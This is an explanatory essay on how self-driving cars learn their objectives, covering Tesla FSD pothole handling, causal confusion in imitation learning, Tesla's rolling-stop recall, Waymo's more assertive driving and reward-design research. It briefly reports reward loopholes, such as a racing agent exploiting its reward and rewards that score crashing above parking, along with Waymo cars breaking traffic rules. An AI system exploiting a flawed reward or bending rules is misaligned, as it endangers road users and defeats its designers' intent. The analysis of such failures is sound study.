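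Tesla's FSD may sometimes steer around potholes already. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD将迎重要升级* (October 2026) describes a tester's video in which version 14.2.2.5 adjusted the car's position so that a pothole passed between the wheels. According to the article, it is unclear whether the network recognised the pothole or reacted to something odd it couldn't identify, and recent versions do this inconsistently. With only one video, it is also possible that the car drifted within its lane and missed the pothole by chance.

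The inconsistency could arise because swerves around potholes are rare in the training data. Electrek puts Tesla's training data at more than ten billion miles, so it probably includes many such swerves, but they may be a tiny share of the total. If one clip in 10,000 contains a pothole swerve, a network that ignores all of them can still match the driver in 99.99% of clips. Using each of those clips 100 times would raise their share to about 1%. Tesla has done something similar for other hazards by searching its fleet's recordings for unusual objects hanging or leaning into the car's path, according to the June notes. Finding potholes this way is harder if the search software can't recognise them.

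Copying can also go wrong when the examples disagree. If half the drivers pass a pothole on the left and the other half pass it equally far to the right, a network trained to predict the average position will drive straight over it. More complex networks can represent both options, but Tesla hasn't said how its own network handles them.

A third possibility is that FSD detects the hole but was trained with too little incentive to avoid it. That could happen if Tesla trained it in a simulator that didn't reproduce the jolt, because the car wouldn't be penalized for driving through.

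Tesla's release notes make this idea somewhat plausible. The June update reduced "unnecessary lane biasing", meaning needless drift to one side of the lane, and Tesla promised steadier lane centring in the October update for older cars. Training that discourages drift could also discourage a useful shift around a hole, unless the training also favours avoiding the hole. But Tesla hasn't explained how it made these changes, and it could have made them without affecting pothole avoidance.

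The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Poor perception probably accounts for much of the problem, because FSD seems to miss large bumps too, but its perception may be poor because such hazards are rare in the training data. If version 15 detects more potholes but hits just as many, it would become more likely that training gives too little weight to avoiding them. Testers could also compare how FSD responds, in good light, to a pothole, a flat dark patch and a box of the same width. If the car avoided only the box, it probably wasn't distinguishing the hole from the patch. If it avoided both the hole and the patch, it would be responding to how the road looks rather than to depth.

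### Copying the driver but missing the cause

Even with plenty of pothole swerves to copy, a network could learn the wrong reason for them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a network learns to brake from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when it is on and ignores pedestrians. This works on recorded driving, where the human's braking has already turned on the light. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for pedestrians. A network trained without the dashboard view has less information but learns to brake based on the road.

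The same thing can happen with a swerve. Suppose a swerve to the left lasts two seconds and is recorded at ten frames per second. A network that repeats the previous frame's steering will be right in 19 of the 20 frames and wrong only in the first, when the driver responded to the pothole. When the car drives on its own, it will never begin the swerve, even though the network was 95% accurate on the recording.

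As with other spurious correlations, more recordings of the same kind don't help. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could work with different sets of inputs, then used trials in the environment or an expert's answers to find which set led to good behaviour. In the brake light example, a few trials in which the policy ignores the light would show that the car then stops for pedestrians.

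In 2018, Waymo researchers ran into the limits of copying human drivers with ChauffeurNet, an experimental driving network. They trained it on the equivalent of 60 days of continuous driving, about 30 million examples, according to The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human driving*. The network learned to respond properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but it often got stuck behind parked cars or crashed into them. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get out of it.

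The researchers therefore created errors artificially. They kept the start and end of a recorded path but moved the car off course in between, so the network had to learn to recover. Some of the altered paths ended in collisions or left the road, which gave the network examples of what to avoid. In the original paper, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale also hid the car's past motion in some of the training examples, so the network couldn't rely on continuing it. The improved network drove a minivan on Waymo's private test track, but Waymo, whose planner was mostly rule-based at the time, did not put it into service.

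Synthetic errors are useful for teaching a car to return to a human driver's path, but they don't show whether that path was a good one. If the recorded driver hit a pothole, the network would learn to steer back towards it. The Waymo researchers concluded that even a large number of demonstrations isn't enough without knowing why the driver acted as they did. Inferring a reward doesn't automatically provide that knowledge either.

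### Rolling stops, written and learned

Many drivers slow down at stop signs without stopping completely. Tesla's cars have had trouble with this habit in two ways.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a function in the test version of FSD let them roll through some junctions where every road has a stop sign. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, a car could do this at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less. Tesla removed the function with a software update and said it knew of no crashes caused by the function.

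Tesla's engineers wrote the conditions and speed limit for rolling stops; the cars hadn't learned the behavior from human drivers. The cars were doing what their designers intended, so the regulator objected to the objective itself. Tesla could easily remove the behavior because it knew which function to switch off.

The problem returned when Tesla began training a network on human driving, because a network that copied typical drivers would have rolled through stop signs without being programmed to. While livestreaming a drive with an early build of version 12 in August 2023, Musk said that very few people come to a complete stop, and that Tesla had to look for examples of those who do.

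Suppose, for illustration, that 5 drivers in 1,000 stop completely. A cloned policy that reproduces those proportions will roll through 99.5% of the time. To make full stops half of the training examples, Tesla would have had to count each of the five clips as much as 199 rolling stops. From the original data, maximum entropy IRL would infer that rolling through is better by ln(995/5) ≈ 5.3 units of reward. That might accurately describe what the drivers wanted, but it would be the wrong objective for a car that has to obey the law.

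Choosing the clips of full stops can also introduce a spurious correlation. The five drivers may have stopped because a car was crossing or a police officer was watching. A network trained heavily on their clips could learn to stop for cross traffic but still roll through an empty junction. Tesla would need clips of drivers who stopped with nobody around, which would be rarer still. A written check, like the safety filter on Motional's cars, could require a full stop without any such examples.

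### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars were known for polite, unassertive driving, but in 2025 people in San Francisco began to notice them driving more assertively. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two Waymos changing lanes in a tunnel where a local driver had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno, south of the city, pulled one over in September for an illegal U-turn.

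Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it needed to do so to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. But he didn't comment on specific incidents, so it isn't clear whether the U-turn resulted from the new approach or was an ordinary mistake. Bindley also doesn't report whether Waymo changed a written rule, a learned reward or its training examples.

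Ludwick's best argument is that traffic rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. When a delivery lorry blocks the lane, a human driver goes around it, and Waymo's cars now do this too. One regular passenger used to avoid Waymos downtown after hers was stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes get closer to other cars than she expects.

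A pothole can create a similar conflict if the only way around it crosses a double line. A car that never crossed the line would have to hit the hole or stop. Human drivers usually cross if the road ahead is clear, and others on the road might find a car that does the same easier to predict than one that stops for no visible reason.

But this argument doesn't justify every human habit. Rolling through a stop sign on an empty street breaks one rule without helping the driver comply with another. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself when it's safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. Bindley also reports a second-hand account of a Waymo that slowed at a junction without stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

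The new style may be worse for people outside the car. One pedestrian said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front, and that he had preferred the cars when they followed the rules strictly. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, passengers tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own, so a car that imitates human drivers may not suit its passengers either.

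Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. This is good evidence that the cars are safe overall, and it weakens the objection that any departure from the law is reckless. However, the figure doesn't compare Waymo's driving before and after the change, so its cars could have become slightly more dangerous to pedestrians while still being much safer than an average driver.

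The risk of a fine helps limit how far human drivers bend traffic rules, and a company whose cars bend the same rules should face a similar risk. When Bindley's article appeared, police in California could not ticket a car without a driver, so the officers in San Bruno could only report the U-turn to a Waymo employee over the car's speaker. A new state law was about to change this.

### What a takeover reveals

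FSD owners provide another kind of evidence each time they take over from the car. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) shows how a car can learn from these interventions. The method assumes that the car's behaviour is good enough while the human leaves it alone. When the human takes over, the method treats the situation as bad and the human's driving as a nearly optimal way back to a good one. It turns these assumptions into limits on the estimated long-run value of each action, then retrains the car and repeats the process.

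The approach needs little human effort. In a real and a simulated driving task, the system learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. Unlike in DAgger, the human can choose when to step in and doesn't have to label every situation. The system also learns from situations where the human doesn't step in.

That last assumption is doubtful for potholes. Suppose FSD drives towards a pothole 1,000 times and the owner takes over 50 times, but the log doesn't show whether the owner noticed the pothole or why they took over. A system that counts every other drive as approval will estimate that owners accept the pothole 95% of the time. If the owner didn't notice the pothole on 600 of the drives, the takeover rate among those who did is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%. If 20 of the 50 takeovers were because of a cyclist or a wrong turn, that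 rate falls to 7.5%.

Records of drivers interrupting Autopilot may leave out the owners who care most about potholes. CleanTechnica's *Tesla “Full Self Driving” Will Include Pothole Avoidance, Vector-Space Bird’s Eye View* (2020) gives potholes as the main reason its writer used Autopilot less, and describes driving manually for minutes at a time on bad stretches. Autopilot was already off there, so the writer had nothing to interrupt. Tesla could learn from the manual driving instead, if it recorded that driving and knew why the driver had switched Autopilot off.

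Since the June 2026 update, Tesla has asked drivers to select a reason on the screen after they take over. This could distinguish takeovers prompted by a pothole from those prompted by a cyclist, if the choices are specific enough. A reason such as "comfort" would cover a pothole, hard braking and a fast bend. The question also appears just after drivers take control, when they have other things to attend to, and those who skip it may differ from those who answer.

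The same update may have made a lack of intervention weaker evidence that the driver approves. It shows drivers how far they have gone without intervening, along with their longest streak. Someone who wants to keep a streak going might let the car hit a shallow pothole they would otherwise have avoided. If training treated this as approval, the car would learn to avoid fewer potholes.

Intervention counts have a similar weakness as a measure of progress. Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions with version 15, but Nedelea points out that the company doesn't give the starting rate or the driving conditions. Even if the figure is right, it may not reflect how well the cars handle potholes, because Tesla might not count a takeover to protect a tyre as critical.

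Tesla also plans to learn the habits of individual owners. According to IT之家's October report, FSD will treat manual lane choices and nudges of the steering wheel as feedback, and will remember an owner's preferred exits and ways of parking. This builds on Preferred Routes, introduced in summer 2026, which favours roads the owner has driven. Version 15 also learns from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of a trip.

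A personal record helps if the reason for the habit stays the same. An owner who nudges the car to the left every morning may be avoiding one pothole. If the system stores this as a preference for the left side of the lane, the car will keep moving over after the council has filled the hole, and may do so on other roads. Storing the location would limit the error on other roads, but the car would still move over where the hole used to be.

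Version 15's handling of speed cameras shows that a car might learn a habit from little evidence. The car can slow down for a camera, but if the owner overrides it twice at the same one, it stores that preference. Suppose an owner overrides the car on one pass in five, each time for a temporary reason such as a lorry close behind. If the two overrides needn't be consecutive, there is a 62% chance that the car will have stored a preference within ten passes. If it had been slowing to the limit rather than below it, it may also have learned to speed.

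Tesla lets owners state some preferences directly. Its Speed Profiles range from a cautious setting called Sloth to more assertive ones, and the car combines the owner's choice with the speed limit and surrounding traffic. If an owner chooses a slower profile, the system doesn't have to infer that preference from a takeover. But a speed setting doesn't specify how far the car should move over to avoid damaging a tyre.

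## A pothole objective written by hand

Takeovers and speed settings don't show how far a car should move over to spare a tyre, but engineers can write that trade-off themselves. *Navigating Potholes* (Wang, Piersall and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator to handle potholes, without human demonstrations. The planner tried different manoeuvres, and the researchers scored the results with a formula they had written. It can therefore fail because of the formula, but not because it copied drivers who missed a pothole or followed the car ahead.

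### Four penalties and their weights

When the car detects a pothole, the planner makes a single decision, choosing a speed and a sideways position within the lane. Ordinary control software then steers the car past the pothole along a smooth curve. The simulator calculates how hard the wheel hit the pothole's edge, how much the car shook and how close the car behind came. The reward is minus the weighted sum of four penalties.

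| Penalty | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | (extra travel time ÷ normal travel time)² | 1 |
| Rear-end risk | (1 ÷ time to collision − 0.33)², added up over all time steps with a time to collision below 3 s | 10 |
| Discomfort | (vertical acceleration)² + (forward or backward acceleration)², both averaged over the manoeuvre | 10 |
| Wheel damage | ((peak force − 10.6 kN) ÷ 4.55 kN)², for forces above 10.6 kN | 20 |

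Time to collision is the gap to the car behind divided by its closing speed. The wheel thresholds come from impact tests on whole vehicles. Damage may begin at 10.6 kilonewtons (kN), and Wang and colleagues treat 15.15 kN as the force at which the rim fails.

To set the weights, they first made sure that the four unweighted penalties were similar in size at a typical pothole, so that none would dominate just because of its units. They then adjusted the weights by experiment to put safety and comfort ahead of speed. They used no data on what drivers or passengers want.

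The weights are a poor guide to the car's priorities. A force at the rim's limit adds 20 penalty points, while a single time step with the car behind 0.7 metres away and closing at 7 m/s adds about 935, even though the weights seem to make the wheel twice as important as a rear-end crash. Taking 10% longer than normal adds only 0.01 points, and if nothing else changed, the car would take up to 5.5 times as long as normal to keep the force from reaching the rim's limit.

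The formula omits sideways acceleration, so it doesn't penalize the discomfort of a violent swerve if the car stays in its lane. The reward Motional learned for DriveIRL did include sideways acceleration as a feature.

### Results at 240 simulated potholes

The first 300 training episodes contained mostly large potholes that were hard to bypass, which taught the planner to slow down. Later episodes added potholes it could steer around. Without this staging, the final scores were lower and varied more between runs.

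Wang and colleagues then tested each method in 240 episodes. In half of them, the car could avoid the pothole without leaving its lane. It approached at 60–120 km/h and detected the pothole 10–100 metres ahead, with another car following 0.5–1.2 seconds behind. The comparison included a car that held its speed, two planners that could only change speed, and a geometric rule that steered around a pothole if it found enough room and otherwise braked.

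| Planner | Avoidable: missed the pothole | Avoidable: rear-end crash | Unavoidable: wheel force within limit | Unavoidable: rear-end crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Speed control only (both planners) | 0% | 11.7% | 54.2% | 13.3% |
| Geometric rule | 30.8% | 11.7% | 54.2% | 13.3% |
| New planner | 92.5% | 0% | 46.7% | 1.7% |

The new planner learned to shift left, shift right or let the pothole pass between the wheels, although nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. In a separate demonstration, it steered past several potholes in a row and sped up between them, after training mainly on one pothole at a time.

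The learned planner's lead over the geometric rule probably overstates the benefit of learning. The study defines avoidable potholes as those a car could steer around, so a rule that steered around only 30.8% of them must have required more room than necessary. The rule also took as long and crashed as often as the planners that could only brake, which suggests that it braked even when it steered. A simple rule that steered without braking would have been a stronger baseline.

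The new planner took about half as long as the braking planners at avoidable potholes, but the reported times look wrong. Wang and colleagues say the times are for 200 metres of road. Driving that far takes at least six seconds at these speeds, but the car that held its speed averaged about 2.5 seconds.

The simulation also made the problem easier than it is on a road. The planner knew each pothole's exact length, width and depth, which a real car's cameras may not measure accurately. There was one car behind and nothing alongside. The vehicle model covered bouncing but not rolling or skidding, so the results can't show whether a quick shift at 120 km/h would destabilize the car. Wang and colleagues list uncertain perception and more realistic vehicle tests as future work.

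### Sparing the wheel can cause a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h, with another car 16 metres behind at the same speed, and brakes at 6 m/s² for a pothole that fills the lane. The driver behind takes a second to react, then brakes at 5 m/s². If the first car slows to 29 km/h, the gap shrinks by 14.4 metres and the cars just avoid a collision. Slowing to 7 km/h would be easier on the wheel, but the car behind would hit the first car because it would need a gap of more than 23.4 metres to slow down in time.

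"Avoid potholes" is therefore an incomplete objective, because it gives no guidance when the car can't avoid one. "Protect the wheel" favours the speed that causes rear-end crashes. "Don't get hit from behind" isn't enough either, because the car that held its speed had no rear-end crashes, but the force on its wheel exceeded the rim's limit at 98 of the 120 unavoidable potholes.

The new planner exceeded the limit 64 times and had two crashes. Compared with holding speed, it saved 34 wheels but added two crashes, or 17 wheels saved per added crash. The braking planners saved another nine wheels but had 14 more crashes. Two crashes are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Nobody chose the ratio directly; it resulted from the weights, the shapes of the penalties and the training. If a broken wheel costs $500 and an average rear-end crash costs more than $8,500, holding speed would have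 been cheaper. That comparison leaves out discomfort and the chance that a broken wheel causes a crash.

Some of the 64 failures were probably impossible for any planner to avoid, because a car travelling at 120 km/h has 0.3 seconds to respond to a pothole it detects 10 metres ahead.

Wang and colleagues appear to be wrong that pothole-related hazards are the second most frequent pre-crash event in the United States, a claim for which they cite three NHTSA reports. In NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a sample of 5,471 crashes, loss of control due to poor road conditions of every kind was the critical event in only 2.0%, compared with 36.2% for turning or crossing at a junction and 22.2% for running off the edge of the road. One of the reports they cite, *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues,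 2009), puts potholes in a single category with puddles and ice. A driver who left the road while dodging a pothole might be counted under another heading, but that wouldn't justify ranking potholes second. The repair bill, which Wang and colleagues put at nearly $3 billion a year, is a better reason to work on the problem.

### Eight checks for a written reward

The pothole formula is more careful than many earlier driving rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, and studied 10 of them in detail. They proposed eight checks for rewards. If a reward fails any of the first four, it has a fault. Failing any of the others is a warning.

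| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward include hints about how to drive, without safeguards? | 13 of 19 papers clearly included such hints |
| 2. Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| 4. Can the car exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one racing car stuck to the centre of the track |
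| 5. Is an outcome missing? | Not counted; ignoring passenger comfort is an example |
| 6. Does it count an outcome twice? | Not counted; separate penalties for crashes and repairs could overlap |
| 7. Did the designers tune it until the car drove well? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

Checks 2 and 3 need only simple arithmetic. The reward in the original paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed, and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculate the score for a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway. The car gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the damage, for a total of 501. A parked car gets 0, so a drive that is certain to end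 in a crash scores higher than staying parked.

Raising the collision penalty to 600 would fix the ranking, since the crash would then score −99. But a completed trip scores 1,003, so driving would still score higher on average than parking even if only one trip in ten succeeded. The penalty would have to be about 500 million points to put the break-even point at one crash per 500,000 km. Few designers would arrive at a number that large by watching a simulated car and adjusting the penalty.

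The most cautious of the nine rewards broke even at about one crash per kilometre. The researchers roughly estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and none of them was commercial software.

One practical reason to keep penalties low is that a learner that crashes constantly at first may find that staying still is the best way to avoid a large penalty. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward that penalized collisions but gave nothing for progress, which produced cars that barely moved. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

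The pothole reward does better on the second check, because it penalizes a near miss from behind far more than a broken rim. It would still draw some objections. Time to collision measures closeness to the car behind, so it gives guidance on avoiding crashes but doesn't count them. The researchers tuned the weights by experiment, and the formula leaves out sideways acceleration and anything beside the car.

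Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers can add outcomes together without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. This method would suit potholes, since wheels already have a price, and it would have required the designer to decide how much worse a rear-end crash is than a damaged wheel. It wouldn't settle who should bear the cost when the car's owner saves a wheel and the driver behind gets hurt.

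The checks take judgement to apply. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, and argues that people can't realistically work out by hand every bad behaviour a reward might encourage in traffic. Knox and colleagues recommend the same checks for rewards learned from demonstrations.

### Treating the written reward as a clue

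A car could also interpret its written reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward covers the target, dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, the reward gives it no reason to go around, so it drives in.

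Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and takes into account where Alice expected the robot to work. It assumes that

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average score, under the intended reward, of the driving that the written reward produces in the designer's test environment. A large β means that the designer is good at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give a probability for each possible intended reward. In a test environment without lava, every weight on lava produces the same driving, so Alice's reward contains no information about lava. The robot can then plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, as some of the off-road vehicles did.

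The same reasoning applies to numbers that the designer did write down. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of 10 for hitting a pothole and 1 for each second of delay, then tests the car at two potholes, one with a two-second detour and one with a 15-second detour. The car takes the first detour and drives over the second pothole, as the engineer wants. Any pothole penalty between 2 and 15 would have produced the same driving. At a new pothole with a 12-second detour, a car that uses the written penalty of 10 drives over it, while a car that uses inverse reward design treats the right choice as uncertain, because penalties above and below 12 both fit the tests.

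Suppose the road ahead is flooded, and the engineer tested only on dry roads and left the penalty for water at zero. The intended penalty might be 0, 5 or 20, and a detour takes 12 seconds. A car that takes the written objective literally drives into the water, while a car that plans for the worst case, a penalty of 20, takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found a simple approximation. The robot computes how it would behave under the written reward in the environment where the designer tested it, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum entropy IRL on the result. Writing a reward therefore doesn't remove reward ambiguity, because on this view the formula provides about as much information as a set of demonstrations in that environment.

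In their grid-world tests, 5% of the ground in the new maps was lava. Robots that used the method and planned cautiously largely avoided it, while robots that followed the reward as written often didn't. The method also handled a spurious correlation, in which two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of ground in training but conflicting ones for lava. The robot headed for a target on which the readings matched. The method still helped when the robot had only raw measurements and no label for lava. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

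The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops that idea by having the system propose difficult test environments and ask the designer to revise the reward for them. In a simplified driving simulator, this method uncovered harder cases and sped up reward design.

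### What to write and what to demonstrate

Writing the objective by hand works well when someone already knows what it should include. For example, impact tests show how much force breaks a rim, so engineers can set that limit without demonstrations of drivers breaking rims. A written objective can also require more than most drivers do, such as a full stop at a stop sign. Engineers can read it and correct it, but it gives no weight to anything its designer forgot.

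Demonstrations are more useful for learning everyday trade-offs, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a jolt, which Wang and colleagues had to determine by experiment. They reveal much less about severe hazards, because careful drivers avoid them.

Engineers could combine them by keeping the four pothole penalties as features and using IRL to learn some of the weights from recorded drives. They would take the formula for wheel damage from physics and learn from drivers how to balance delay against comfort. The recordings would have to include the car behind, since a driver might brake gently for the passengers' comfort or to avoid being hit from behind. Engineers would probably still have to set the weights on broken rims and crashes by hand, because few recordings would contain them.

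*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simpler combination for a car trying to escape slow traffic on a simulated highway. The method adds a fixed bonus of 2 to the written reward for each action the demonstrator took, regardless of the reason for it. If hitting a pothole scores 1.5 points worse than going round it, and the demonstrator hit the pothole without seeing it, the bonus makes hitting it score higher.

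According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers often pair rule-based rewards with learned ones, which cover qualities that are hard to write as rules. One system it describes learns to judge driving from people's choices between pairs of examples. DriveIRL instead used a hand-written filter alongside its learned reward.

Inverse reward design offers a more principled way to combine the two kinds of evidence, since it already treats a written reward as a set of demonstrations. The engineer's two tests put the pothole penalty between 2 and 15. Suppose recorded drivers accept a six-second detour to avoid a similar pothole but refuse a nine-second one. If they choose consistently and want what the engineer wants, the penalty lies between 6 and 9, and the car should drive over the pothole rather than take the 12-second detour. If the drivers also drove only on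 dry roads, the penalty for floodwater could still be 0, 5 or 20. The car would have to take the detour or ask, unless the engineer's tests had included a flooded road.
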